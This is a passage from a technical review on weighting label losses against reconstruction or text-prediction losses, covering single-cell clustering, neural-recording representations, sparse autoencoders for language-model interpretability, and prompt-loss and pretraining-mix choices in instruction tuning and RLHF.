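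Suppose one dimension of an autoencoder's representation separates two cell types and another separates dividing cells from resting ones. If the encoder multiplies the second dimension by 100 and the decoder divides it by 100, the reconstruction error doesn't change, but a clustering method that relies on distances will group the cells by whether they are dividing instead of by type. Two autoencoders that reconstruct the data equally well could therefore lead researchers to find different groups.

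A triplet loss is one way to settle the layout. It takes an anchor cell a, a cell p of the same category and a cell n of a different one, and computes

max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin, 0 )

where d is a distance. The loss is zero once the cell from the other category is further away than the cell from the same category by at least the margin.

The triplet loss is less likely to merge finer states than the supervised contrastive loss, which is lowest when each class has collapsed to a point. Suppose two states of one type are at positions 0 and 1, another type is at 5, and the margin is 1. For an anchor at 0, the loss is max(1 − 5 + 1, 0) = 0, so the loss does not pull the two states together. If the other type is at 1.5 instead, the loss is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and training can lower it by moving the other type away or by pulling the two states together. Reconstruction error would usually favour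 moving the other type, because merging the states removes information the decoder uses. The finer states are most likely to merge when types are similar, the representation has little capacity, or the label weight is high.

A triplet loss can also be the term weighed against the label loss. *Conditional Similarity Triplets Enable Covariate-Informed Representations of Single-Cell Data* trains a model on protein measurements from many cells per sample, with a yes/no clinical outcome as the label. Its loss is α times the outcome loss plus 1 − α times a triplet loss, so α is the label weight w. The triplets are based on how similar the samples are in their covariates, which are other recorded information about them. Both losses therefore use information other than the cell measurements, and lowering w moves the representation towards the covariates instead of towards the structure of the measurements.

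### When a check repeats the training

A test of whether groups are real must be able to fail. Cao and colleagues tested their four PCA groups by comparing the groups' average behaviour scores, but those scores summarise the same 82 ratings that were used to form the groups. The very large differences in the PCA column of the table are therefore not independent evidence for the groups.

Large differences on the ratings don't distinguish four kinds of children from one continuous range. If children's scores followed a bell curve along a single scale, with no distinct groups, k-means, the clustering method that Cao and colleagues used, would still cut the curve into four slices. The slices would account for 88% of the variation in the scores, and for 770 children F would be about 1,900, more than twice the largest value in the table. Parents' reports, or the children's progress some years later,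 would be a more independent test.

Labels make the same mistake easier to make. In the lymphoma study described at the start, Bair and Tibshirani clustered patients on the 25 genes, out of 7,399, with the strongest link to survival. Even if no gene had a real link to survival, the 25 best would have p-values below about 0.0034 by chance. Clustering the same patients on those genes would tend to produce groups with different survival, and the difference would look like a discovery. Bair and Tibshirani avoided this by testing the groups in patients whose data they had not used to choose the genes.

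Held-out data don't remove every kind of circularity. If a model learns from cell-type labels and then separates the types in new cells, the result shows only that the labels are predictable, not that they mark natural groups or that any finer structure has survived. *SeuratIntegrate*, a software package for combining single-cell datasets, lists scores that depend on cell-type labels, such as how pure the neighbourhoods are, and others that don't. A model that collapsed each type to a single point could do very well on many of the label-based scores, but it would fail one of the others, which measures whether differences between the stages of cell division have survived.

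*scHNTL* notes that the categories in a triplet loss may be clusters that the method itself found during training. Each round of training then pulls the members of a cluster closer together, so the final clusters look more distinct than the original data would suggest. A silhouette score computed on the learned representation therefore mostly measures how well training worked.

### Checks that could have failed

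Shuffling the labels is a simple way to test whether a method can find structure that isn't in the data. When Orouji and colleagues trained TRACE on shuffled categories, the separation between categories fell from 0.38 to 0.003. It would probably have stayed high if they had measured it on scans that the model had memorised. Shuffling the rat's positions and directions removed the loop from CEBRA's representation and raised the median error in locating the rat from 5.8 to 44.7 centimetres. These controls don't show which features of the data the real labels track. For example, Orouji and colleagues note that their dolphin images had mostly blue backgrounds, so the model could have separated some categories by colour.

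When researchers simulate data from known hidden factors, they can compare a learned representation directly with the truth, but the result depends on what they build into the simulation. Schneider and colleagues simulated 100 neurons driven by two hidden factors, and CEBRA trained on behaviour recovered the factors better than three other methods. Because the behaviour label set the average position of both factors, the simulation couldn't show what a label makes a model miss. Sani and colleagues simulated states in which only some dimensions affected behaviour. DPAD predicted behaviour as well as the true model, even when it had only as many dimensions as affected behaviour. This test included variation irrelevant to behaviour, but both the simulated systems and the models fitted to them were linear.

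Held-out data can show whether a finding extends beyond the training examples. In a monkey's reaching task, a 16-dimensional CEBRA model explained 88% of the variation in hand position on 26 held-out trials, compared with 74% for a regression on all the neurons. Those trials came from the same monkey as the training data, so the result doesn't show that other monkeys' brains work the same way.

New subjects are a harder test, and labels complicate it too. Schneider and colleagues found that representations from different rats matched closely after a linear adjustment, more closely than those from other methods. But when position determines which samples are paired in training, the model arranges every rat's activity by position, so the label supplies part of the agreement. Agreement between rats when time determines the pairs would be better evidence of shared structure. Schneider and colleagues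 also pretrained a model on some of the rats and adapted it to one it hadn't seen. One training step cut the error in locating that rat by 10 centimetres, and the model reached a low error sooner than one trained from scratch. Adaptation used the new rat's positions, so the test shows only that the pretrained model is a good starting point for a new rat.

None of these checks shows that a factor affects the behaviour it predicts. To show that, researchers have to change the activity itself, as in the stimulation experiment for the mouse stress network.

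## What happens when sparse autoencoders are also trained on outcomes?

Researchers can change activity far more easily in an artificial network than in a brain because they can read and overwrite every number in it, but working out what the numbers mean is harder. At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation, called superposition, is that the network has more concepts to represent than numbers in the list, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many numbers.

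A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that tries to untangle these patterns. Its input x is the activity at one layer. In the basic form that Karvonen (2025) gives in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, it computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the entries of h, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of h is a *feature*, and the matching column of W_D is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. These directions form the dictionary. There are usually many more features than numbers in x, so capacity depends mainly on how many features can be active at once. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of h.

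To interpret a feature, researchers usually ask a language model what the texts that activate it have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge this way and could manipulate it to make a chatbot mention the bridge in every response.

A sparse autoencoder trained on this loss has a label weight of 0. To bring in outcomes, some researchers score how the reconstruction affects the network's output, others tie some features to human labels, and others use an outcome only to select features after training.

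### Training on the network's own output

Like PCA, a sparse autoencoder trained on squared error favours large variations in the activity, whether or not the network uses them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that it may therefore use much of its dictionary for unimportant features. They use the network's own prediction as the outcome, so they need no human labels. They replace the activity at one layer with its reconstruction, run the rest of the frozen network, and compare the new next-token probabilities with the original ones.

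They compared three objectives, each with the same kind of sparsity penalty:

- **Local:** rebuild the activity at the chosen layer (w = 0).
- **End-to-end:** match the network's output probabilities, with no reconstruction loss (w = 1).
- **End-to-end with downstream reconstruction:** match the output probabilities and also the activity at every later layer.

The table compares three sparse autoencoders that preserve performance about equally well at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Each started with 46,080 features to represent the layer's 768 numbers. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rises from its normal 3.139 when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activity.

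| Objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Local training needed about twice as many active features as either alternative. Doubling its data or enlarging its dictionary didn't noticeably help. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

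Local training also produced more features with nearly parallel directions, a sign that it had split concepts into finer variants. Pure end-to-end training gave quite different features when Braun and colleagues repeated it with another random seed, and it moved the activity at later layers far from the original. The outcome alone doesn't determine the features, because many dictionaries can produce the same output, some by routes that the network doesn't normally use.

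Adding downstream reconstruction solved most of this problem. Training with two different random seeds now gave similar features, and activity in the later layers was about as close to the original as with local training. Many of the features resembled local ones, but a separate group pointed in very different directions. The features were at least as easy to interpret as local ones in a test where one language model described a feature and another used the description to predict when it would be active.

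Karvonen asked whether the output needs to guide training from the start. He trained on reconstruction alone and added the output loss only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. For each batch he rescaled the output loss to equal the reconstruction loss, so each contributed half of the total. Before rescaling, the reconstruction loss was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the output loss, so the label weight in raw units was between 0.98 and 0.999.

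This short finetune closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original network and the one with reconstructed activity. In most settings it matched or beat end-to-end training on the same amount of data, in about half the training time. It did worse when only 20 features could be active at once. Several other small corrections brought similar gains, and combining them added little. Karvonen concludes that reconstruction training leaves one common error that is easy to correct. If so, much of the benefit of the output loss comes from adjusting features that reconstruction training has already found.

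Training on the output throughout may produce different features, as Braun and colleagues' results also suggest. Karvonen's fully end-to-end models had similar prediction losses to the finetuned ones but scored lower on several measures in SAEBench, a set of tests of how well features isolate concepts. He offers two possible explanations. End-to-end training must process whole passages in order, and the resulting correlation between neighbouring examples may harm learning. Alternatively, the features may be closer to what the network computes but harder for people to interpret. Finetuning improved some scores on these tests and lowered others.

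### Reserving features for human labels

Training a sparse autoencoder on reconstruction or on the network's output does not guarantee a feature for a concept that a researcher cares about, such as toxic language. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) first tested an ordinary sparse autoencoder for Llama 3, a language model from Meta, by finding the single feature that best detected a labelled concept. That feature was 75% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Removing it and using the next best one lowered accuracy by only 5 points, so the concept was spread over several features. The autoencoder scored 0.34 on their overall measure, where 1 means that one feature captures a concept perfectly and no other feature captures it.

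The *guided* sparse autoencoder reserves one feature for each labelled concept. Its loss adds a term that trains those features to match the labels, while the rest of the dictionary learns from reconstruction alone. Dividing the reconstruction error by the size of the activity gives the two terms comparable scales. In tests on toxicity, writing style and private attributes, the reserved features isolated their concepts better than ordinary ones, and amplifying or suppressing them steered the model's text with less loss of quality.

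In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examine how such labels affect the rest of the dictionary. They gave GPT-2 questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question asked for one of six kinds of fact, such as a birth city or a university. Six features, called slots, were each assigned one kind of fact, and 10,000 others were left free. Training began with only the reconstruction and sparsity losses. A later stage added three more: one to activate the correct slot, one to predict the answer from the slots, and one to penalise correlation between the slots and the free features.

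At layer 6, the correct slot was the most active one for 91% of questions with wordings that the model hadn't seen. To test whether the slots control the model's answers, the researchers added the direction of a different slot to the model's activity. Amplifying the university slot during a question about a birth date, for example, made the model answer "Wesleyan University". Such swaps gave the correct new answer 85% of the time at a moderate strength and 23% at five times that strength.

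Without the penalty on correlation, the correct slot was still the most active one for 69% of new wordings, but only 5% of swaps worked. AlignSAE attributes this to leakage, in which the free features also carry information about the labelled concept, so changing the slot alone has little effect. Training on labels therefore also has to remove the named concepts from the free features.

Skipping the unsupervised first stage raised the reconstruction error by 61% and the sparsity loss about 13-fold, although the slots still matched the labels about as well. This comparison doesn't show how much the labels themselves increase the error, which would require measuring it at the same layer before and after the label stage. AlignSAE reports an error about 1,100 times higher at layer 6, where the slots work, than at layer 0, where they don't. But the activity differs between layers in scale and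 complexity, so much of that gap may be unrelated to the labels.

AlignSAE also warns that the one-to-one match between slots and concepts comes from the training objective and may not reflect how the model organises its knowledge. Its experiments used a small model and mostly synthetic questions with clearly defined categories. A vaguer concept, such as sycophancy, would be a harder test.

Other designs vary how much of the dictionary the labels control. *Concept-SAE* (2025) trains one part of an image model's sparse autoencoder to predict whether and where each named concept is present, and leaves another part free to find new features. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) uses labels to control the whole dictionary. Human-defined concepts fix the structure of the sparse representation, so the basic version needs no encoder or sparsity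 penalty, and training fits only the decoder. The resulting directions match the chosen concepts by design, but no features are left free to represent unnamed concepts.

### Using the outcome only to select features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains its features without the outcome. Its method, HypotheSAEs, searches a collection of texts for concepts that predict an outcome, such as which headlines get more clicks. An existing model first turns each text into 1,536 numbers, from which a sparse autoencoder learns about a thousand features. A lasso regression then keeps a chosen number of features that predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts that activate each remaining feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and describes the difference in words.

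This is staged training with w = 0 for the features and w = 1 for the selection. It produces a list of hypotheses, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", that can be tested on new texts without the sparse autoencoder. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which held-out texts contained each concept, then tested all the concepts together in one regression. This avoids the circular validation described in the last section, because the test uses neither the training texts nor the feature values.

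The table shows how many of the 20 hypotheses per dataset significantly predicted the outcome on held-out texts. The outcomes were clicks on headlines, star ratings of restaurants and the political party of speakers in the US Congress.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Headlines | Restaurants | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | sparse autoencoder, then selection by outcome | 15 | 15 | 15 |
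| NLParam | small network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| BERTopic | clusters of similar texts, then selection by outcome | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| HypoGeniC | language model shown labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 |

The comparison with NLParam is the most relevant to the choice of objective, because HypotheSAEs and NLParam start from the same 1,536 numbers but NLParam learns its features from the outcome. A network trained on the outcome can combine several concepts in one feature. Movva and colleagues suggest that their method explores more hypotheses because it learns features separately from the prediction task. To limit costs, they trained NLParam on at most 20,000 texts, which put it at a disadvantage on the restaurant and Congress datasets. But on the headlines dataset, both methods used the full training set, and HypotheSAEs still found three times as many significant hypotheses.

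Finding more hypotheses didn't always lead to better predictions. HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in restaurant ratings than HypotheSAEs (78% compared with 76%), but one of its most predictive hypotheses was disappointment with the overall dining experience, which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found complaints that were more specific, such as food poisoning and rude staff.

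Lists of phrases from a well-known earlier study of Congress predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74.

Movva and colleagues prove a bound that links a feature to its description. A feature's separation is the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that activate it and texts that don't. The description's separation can differ from the feature's by at most

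(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts without the concept, share of texts that don't activate the feature)

If precision and recall are both 0.9, and the concept and the feature each occur in a tenth of the texts, the bound is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. For headlines, the significant hypotheses had separations between 0.09 and 0.26, so even a good description could in principle lose much of a feature's predictive value. The bound explains why accurate descriptions matter, but the evidence for each hypothesis comes from the held-out test.

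The main weakness of this approach is that the sparse autoencoder may not learn a feature for a predictive concept that accounts for little of the variation in the texts. Staged training had the same weakness with brain recordings. One advantage is that the selection step works with any statistical model, so it can use extra information without changes to the sparse autoencoder. For example, *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features while accounting for other variables that a researcher specifies.

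### Tests against probes trained on labels

When a researcher already has labels for a concept, the simplest alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe on the network's original activity. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, using activity from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-weight language model from Google. For the sparse autoencoder, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the yes and no examples. They compared this with logistic regression and four other standard methods applied to the original activity.

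One study tested whether adding a sparse autoencoder to a practitioner's options improves results. For each task, it selected the method with the best validation score and measured that method's AUC on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the sparse autoencoder was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than without that option. Adding the option also gave no average benefit when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some labels were wrong, the sparse autoencoder did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

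The sparse autoencoder also did worse on test data of a different kind from its training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, so the feature responded more to the English phrase than to its meaning.

Their results also depend on the strength of the comparison. Using only the last token of each text, the sparse autoencoder beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets. Using its highest activations across the whole text, it beat last-token probes 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the probes on the original activity could also use every token.

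Peng and colleagues describe a second large evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, which covered 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and finetuning were also better than sparse autoencoders at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these two studies, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

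### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reply that all of these tests start from a concept that someone has already named. A probe works well there because it can use all the information in the activity, whereas a reconstruction always loses some. They argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful when researchers are looking for unknown concepts, as in HypotheSAEs. Mistakes also do less harm in that setting, because researchers can test a proposed concept on the texts and discard it if it fails, while an unreliable detector keeps giving wrong answers. The five people who wrote this reply also wrote the HypotheSAEs paper.

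This distinction explains most of the results but not all of them. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested a form of discovery by using features to look for faults in datasets. In a set of texts written by people or by ChatGPT, one feature that separated the two groups responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. A logistic regression trained on the same labels was also most active on punctuation when run over millions of other tokens, so it could have led them to the same fault. They concede that a probe like this gives only one direction per label, whereas a sparse autoencoder can separate several independent patterns.

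Another of their datasets suggests a benefit of learning features without labels. It labels sentences as grammatical or not, and a vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single sparse autoencoder feature agreed with the vote much more often than a logistic regression trained on the original labels. The regression had probably learned some of the labelling errors, whereas the feature was learned without labels, which were used only to select it. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

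Labelled slots are a different answer to the negative results because they are meant for control as well as detection. In a second AlignSAE experiment, with 20 relations between people and other entities, a linear probe identified the relation almost perfectly. Yet using the slots switched the model's answer more often than changing the activity along the probe's directions did, so a direction that detects a concept is not necessarily the best one for changing it. The slots also worked about four times as often as an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

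Discovery also depends on whether a dictionary's features match concepts that people recognise. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features from two image models to attributes that people had marked in the images, then altered one attribute at a time to see whether the matching feature responded. Of the measures they compared, only their own reliably distinguished trained sparse autoencoders from untrained ones. On these measures, a larger dictionary sometimes made features respond less faithfully to their matched attributes, so adding features to find more concepts can make individual features harder to trust.

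## Should a language model keep learning to predict text while it learns from labels?

The sparse autoencoders in the last section describe a language model that has finished training. Developers face the same choice between inputs and labels earlier, when they train the language model itself. It learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it, with the loss

−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

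Predicting the next token is an unsupervised objective because the text itself supplies that token. Labels come in several forms. A task label records, for example, whether a film review is positive. An example answer shows a good reply to an instruction, and a human rating records which of several replies people prefer. Training on example answers uses the same formula as training on text, and the two objectives differ only in which tokens they score.

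Developers usually train language models in stages. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four: pretraining on general text, midtraining on a smaller selection such as mathematics and code, supervised fine-tuning on instructions with model answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a score for each. The label weight is 0 in the first two stages and 1 in the last two. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on adapting large models to operations research, gives the usual reason for this order, which is that training on text determines what a model knows and instruction data then controls how it responds.

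Later training stages can damage abilities learned in earlier ones. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on about 5,300 instructions with answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies with those of an older OpenAI model, rose from almost zero to 16%. But its average score on 18 standard language tasks fell from 49.3 to 45.3, and its commonsense reasoning score fell from 75.9 to 66.1. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning typically lowers general ability, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model lowers it least. One remedy is to keep some text prediction in the loss while training on labels.

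### Predicting the text of the labelled examples

The first GPT model, from 2018, did this in the simplest way. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it on labelled tasks. The second stage used

label loss + 0.5 × text loss

which gives a label weight of 0.67. The text loss covered the labelled examples themselves, so the model went on predicting text without needing the books again.

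The two losses differ in scale here too. The pretrained model's loss on the books averaged about 2.9 nats per token, and even half of that is about twice the loss from guessing a yes/no label.

Radford and colleagues also fine-tuned the model without the text loss. The table compares the scores, which are accuracies for some tasks and correlations or F1 scores for others. (F1 combines precision and recall.)

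| Task | Labels only | Labels and text |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 47.9 | 45.4 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Do two news sentences match? (MRPC) | 84.9 | 82.3 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Does a passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 86.9 | 88.1 |
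| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 54.4 | 56.0 |
| Average | 75.0 | 74.7 |

The paper reports that the text loss improved generalisation and sped up training, but in this table it helped four tasks, hurt four, and slightly lowered the average. The paper suggests that larger datasets benefit and smaller ones don't, but RTE gained the most with only 2,490 examples. By comparison, skipping pretraining lowered the average to 59.9. Almost all the benefit of learning from text therefore came from pretraining.

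### Counting errors on the prompt

The same question arises in instruction tuning, where each example consists of a prompt and a target answer. Most developers ignore errors on the prompt, so the label weight w is 1. A *prompt loss weight* v, between 0 and 1, scales the errors on the prompt, while errors on the answer keep their full weight. Per token, the label weight is then 1/(1 + v), which falls from 1 to 0.5 as v rises from 0 to 1. At v = 1, the loss is ordinary text prediction over the whole example.

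OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users set v, with a default of 0.01, until it removed the setting in January 2024. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested ten values of v on two versions of Llama with 7 billion weights, using three datasets and 13 benchmarks. To get data with short answers, they reversed a dataset with long answers, so that the model saw an answer and had to predict the instruction behind it.

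The length of prompts and answers changes what v means. If every token counts equally apart from v, the answers' share of the total weight follows from the average lengths they report:

| Data | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | v = 0.01 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.24 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 21 | 163 | 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 89% |
| Short answers | 179 | 15 | 89% | 45% | 25% | 8% |

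With long answers, the prompt gets at most 11% of the weight at any value of v, and Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant effect of v on these data. With short answers, performance rose and then fell as v increased. The fitted curve peaked at v = 0.24, where the prompts had three quarters of the weight.

That peak is an average over benchmarks with different best values of v. Scores on four benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests, were highest with v between 0.01 and 0.1, while scores on the two benchmarks of long written replies rose steadily until v was close to 1. The gains were about 20 percentage points for long replies and under 2 for multiple-choice and short answers. Six translation tests showed no clear pattern. Each setting had a single training run.

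Huerta-Enochian and Ko suggest two mechanisms. Small values of v kept the model's weights closer to their pretrained values, and values above about 0.1 reduced memorisation of the training answers. They also compared prompt loss with four standard regularisers, including weight decay and dropout. Prompt loss beat all four when they rescaled each benchmark to the same range, but the methods' plain average scores were almost identical.

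Shi and colleagues compared v = 0 with v = 1 on Llama 2, leaving out the fixed formatting tokens. The table shows four of their seven main datasets.

| Training data | 18 language tasks: v = 0 | v = 1 | AlpacaEval win rate: v = 0 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpagasus Alpaca (5,305 examples) | 45.3 | 47.5 | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Alpagasus Dolly (9,229) | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| Less MMLU Chat (13,533) | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4% | 9.8% |
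| LIMA (1,030) | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1% | 32.9% |

Counting the prompt recovered about half the lost score on the language tasks in the first two rows. The paper's headline claim that the win rate more than doubled comes from the third row, where both models rarely won. The gains were larger when prompts were long relative to answers and when there were fewer examples, which suggests that counting the prompt reduces overfitting. On LIMA, the model that also learned the prompts had a higher loss on its training answers (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32).

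Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) ran the largest search in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They gave prompt and answer tokens separate loss weights, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and trained five models on three datasets, for 525 runs in all. The usual setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for answers, never had the best average over five benchmarks. The best setting scored 6.55% higher than the usual one on average, in relative terms.

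These results are weaker evidence than they look. Each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset was tested with 35 settings, so even if all the settings were equally good, the usual one would have a 65% chance of never coming first. Choosing the best setting and measuring its gain on the same benchmarks also inflated the gains. Nine of the 15 gains were under 5%, but the other six were over 10%, which is harder to explain by luck.

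When the prompt weight is zero, lowering the answer weight only makes the whole loss smaller, and w stays at 1. Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, did best on the largest dataset with a prompt weight of zero, so its 1.6% gain there came only from rescaling the loss. The largest gain, 20%, came from the same model on Alpaca-Cleaned, with a weight of 0.6 on prompts and 0.4 on answers. Each prompt token counted for more than each answer token, but the answers are so much longer that they still had about 84% of the total weight, by the lengths in the first table.

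Chatterjee and colleagues also found that a higher prompt weight worked better on datasets with longer answers, which seems to contradict the two earlier studies. But the rank correlation was 0.5 across three datasets, the weakest positive value possible for three untied items. The claims may be compatible anyway, because a weight of 0.4 gives a short prompt a small share of the loss but can make a long prompt outweigh the answer.

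With the largest dataset, training on the prompts alone (w = 0) also improved on the pretrained model's results on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. A developer with many user requests and few model answers could therefore still improve a model by training on the requests.

### Mixing general text into training on ratings

InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, learned from human ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on model answers. They then asked people to rank several replies to the same prompt and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write replies that the reward model scored highly. It maximised

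average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of log π(text)

Here r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The β term penalises replies that were unlikely under the starting model. The γ term trains the model to predict passages from GPT-3's pretraining data.

They set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many text passages as replies. Ignoring the β term, this γ gives a label weight of 0.03, though the reward and the text loss are in different units.

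Without the text term, the model scored lower on standard tasks. The table gives scores for the versions with 175 billion weights, prompted with a few solved examples. All scores are percentages except those for translation.

| Test | GPT-3 | Ratings only | Ratings and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or sorting (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
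| Plausible endings (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Truthful, informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Text prediction recovered all of the loss on two of the tasks and most of it on DROP and translation. People's preferences between replies hardly changed. Text prediction recovered less of the loss when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP, the score without examples fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding text prediction raised it only to 15.2.

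The last row shows that adding text prediction reversed part of the gain in truthfulness. The loss was larger with another prompt, which included instructions to answer carefully and to say "I have no comment" when unsure. With that prompt, 58.8% of answers were truthful and informative after training on ratings only, compared with 31.5% when text prediction was added. The pretraining data came mostly from the internet, so rewarding the model for predicting it may also have restored a tendency to repeat common mistakes.

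Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger β penalty could replace training on text. On the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its normal value didn't restore the scores, and the reward fell sharply. Shi and colleagues found that a similar penalty during instruction tuning kept language-task scores close to their original level but removed almost all of the model's ability to follow instructions. Keeping a model close to the old model's replies is evidently a poor substitute for training on text, at least when the penalty covers only the kinds of prompt in the new data.

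Adding text also doubled the training time. With half as much text, the model's loss on pretraining data often rose during training.

### Overlapping the stages

Research in 2026 has treated the order and overlap of the stages as something to choose. Song and colleagues start from a mathematical link between reinforcement learning and text prediction. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and p is the model's chance of answering prompt x correctly. Then

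∇ log p = average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the correct answers y

Raising the log of the success rate is thus the same as ordinary next-token training on the model's own correct answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each correct answer gets a weight of one over the success rate, while wrong answers get zero. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 4. The weights add up to 16 whenever at least one answer is correct, so a hard problem with one success counts as much as an easy one. Text and rewards now use the same loss, and the proportion of tokens from each source sets the balance, with no separate coefficient to tune.

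One study trained a small model, with 124 million weights, on 20 billion tokens of general text, 510 million tokens of worked solutions to reasoning puzzles, and puzzles with checkable answers. Staged training used these one after another, while mixed training blended worked solutions into the end of pretraining and into reinforcement learning. The best mixed models solved more puzzles than the best staged ones, including puzzles larger than any in training. Before reinforcement learning, the mixed models also kept their general abilities better than the staged ones. But mixed training had more settings to choose from, and staged training was more accurate at intermediate amounts of computing.

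The closest of their tests to InstructGPT's design added general text during reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out text fell, but reasoning accuracy declined in most comparisons and scores on general benchmarks improved only slightly. The much smaller model may have had less capacity for both kinds of skill, although the type of reward also differed.

In a second experiment, a model with 760 million weights learned mathematics through reinforcement learning while up to 5% of its tokens came from web text, code and mathematics, so w was roughly 0.95 or higher. Accuracy barely changed on mathematics and generally improved on science questions, but fell on coding as the share of text rose. Stopping the text halfway through training improved coding accuracy, but the model kept less of its gain in predicting text. After further training on coding, the models that had seen text were more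 accurate than the staged model, and the one with the most text did best.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed data from the second stage of training into pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data after the second stage. In their main test, the second stage used texts about music and the third used texts about chemistry. After the second stage, models predicted the music texts almost equally well whether or not they had seen them in pretraining. After the third, the models that had seen them in pretraining had forgotten less.

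They then fixed the total at one pass through the music texts and varied how much of it came early. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best immediate result, but some early exposure gave better retention. This test compares two kinds of text, so it concerns timing more than labels, but early exposure also helped when the second stage used instructions with answers. Song and colleagues saw a similar delayed effect. Their staged model was the more accurate one on the practised puzzles before reinforcement learning, but the less accurate one afterwards. Comparing methods right after the label stage can therefore favour the wrong one.

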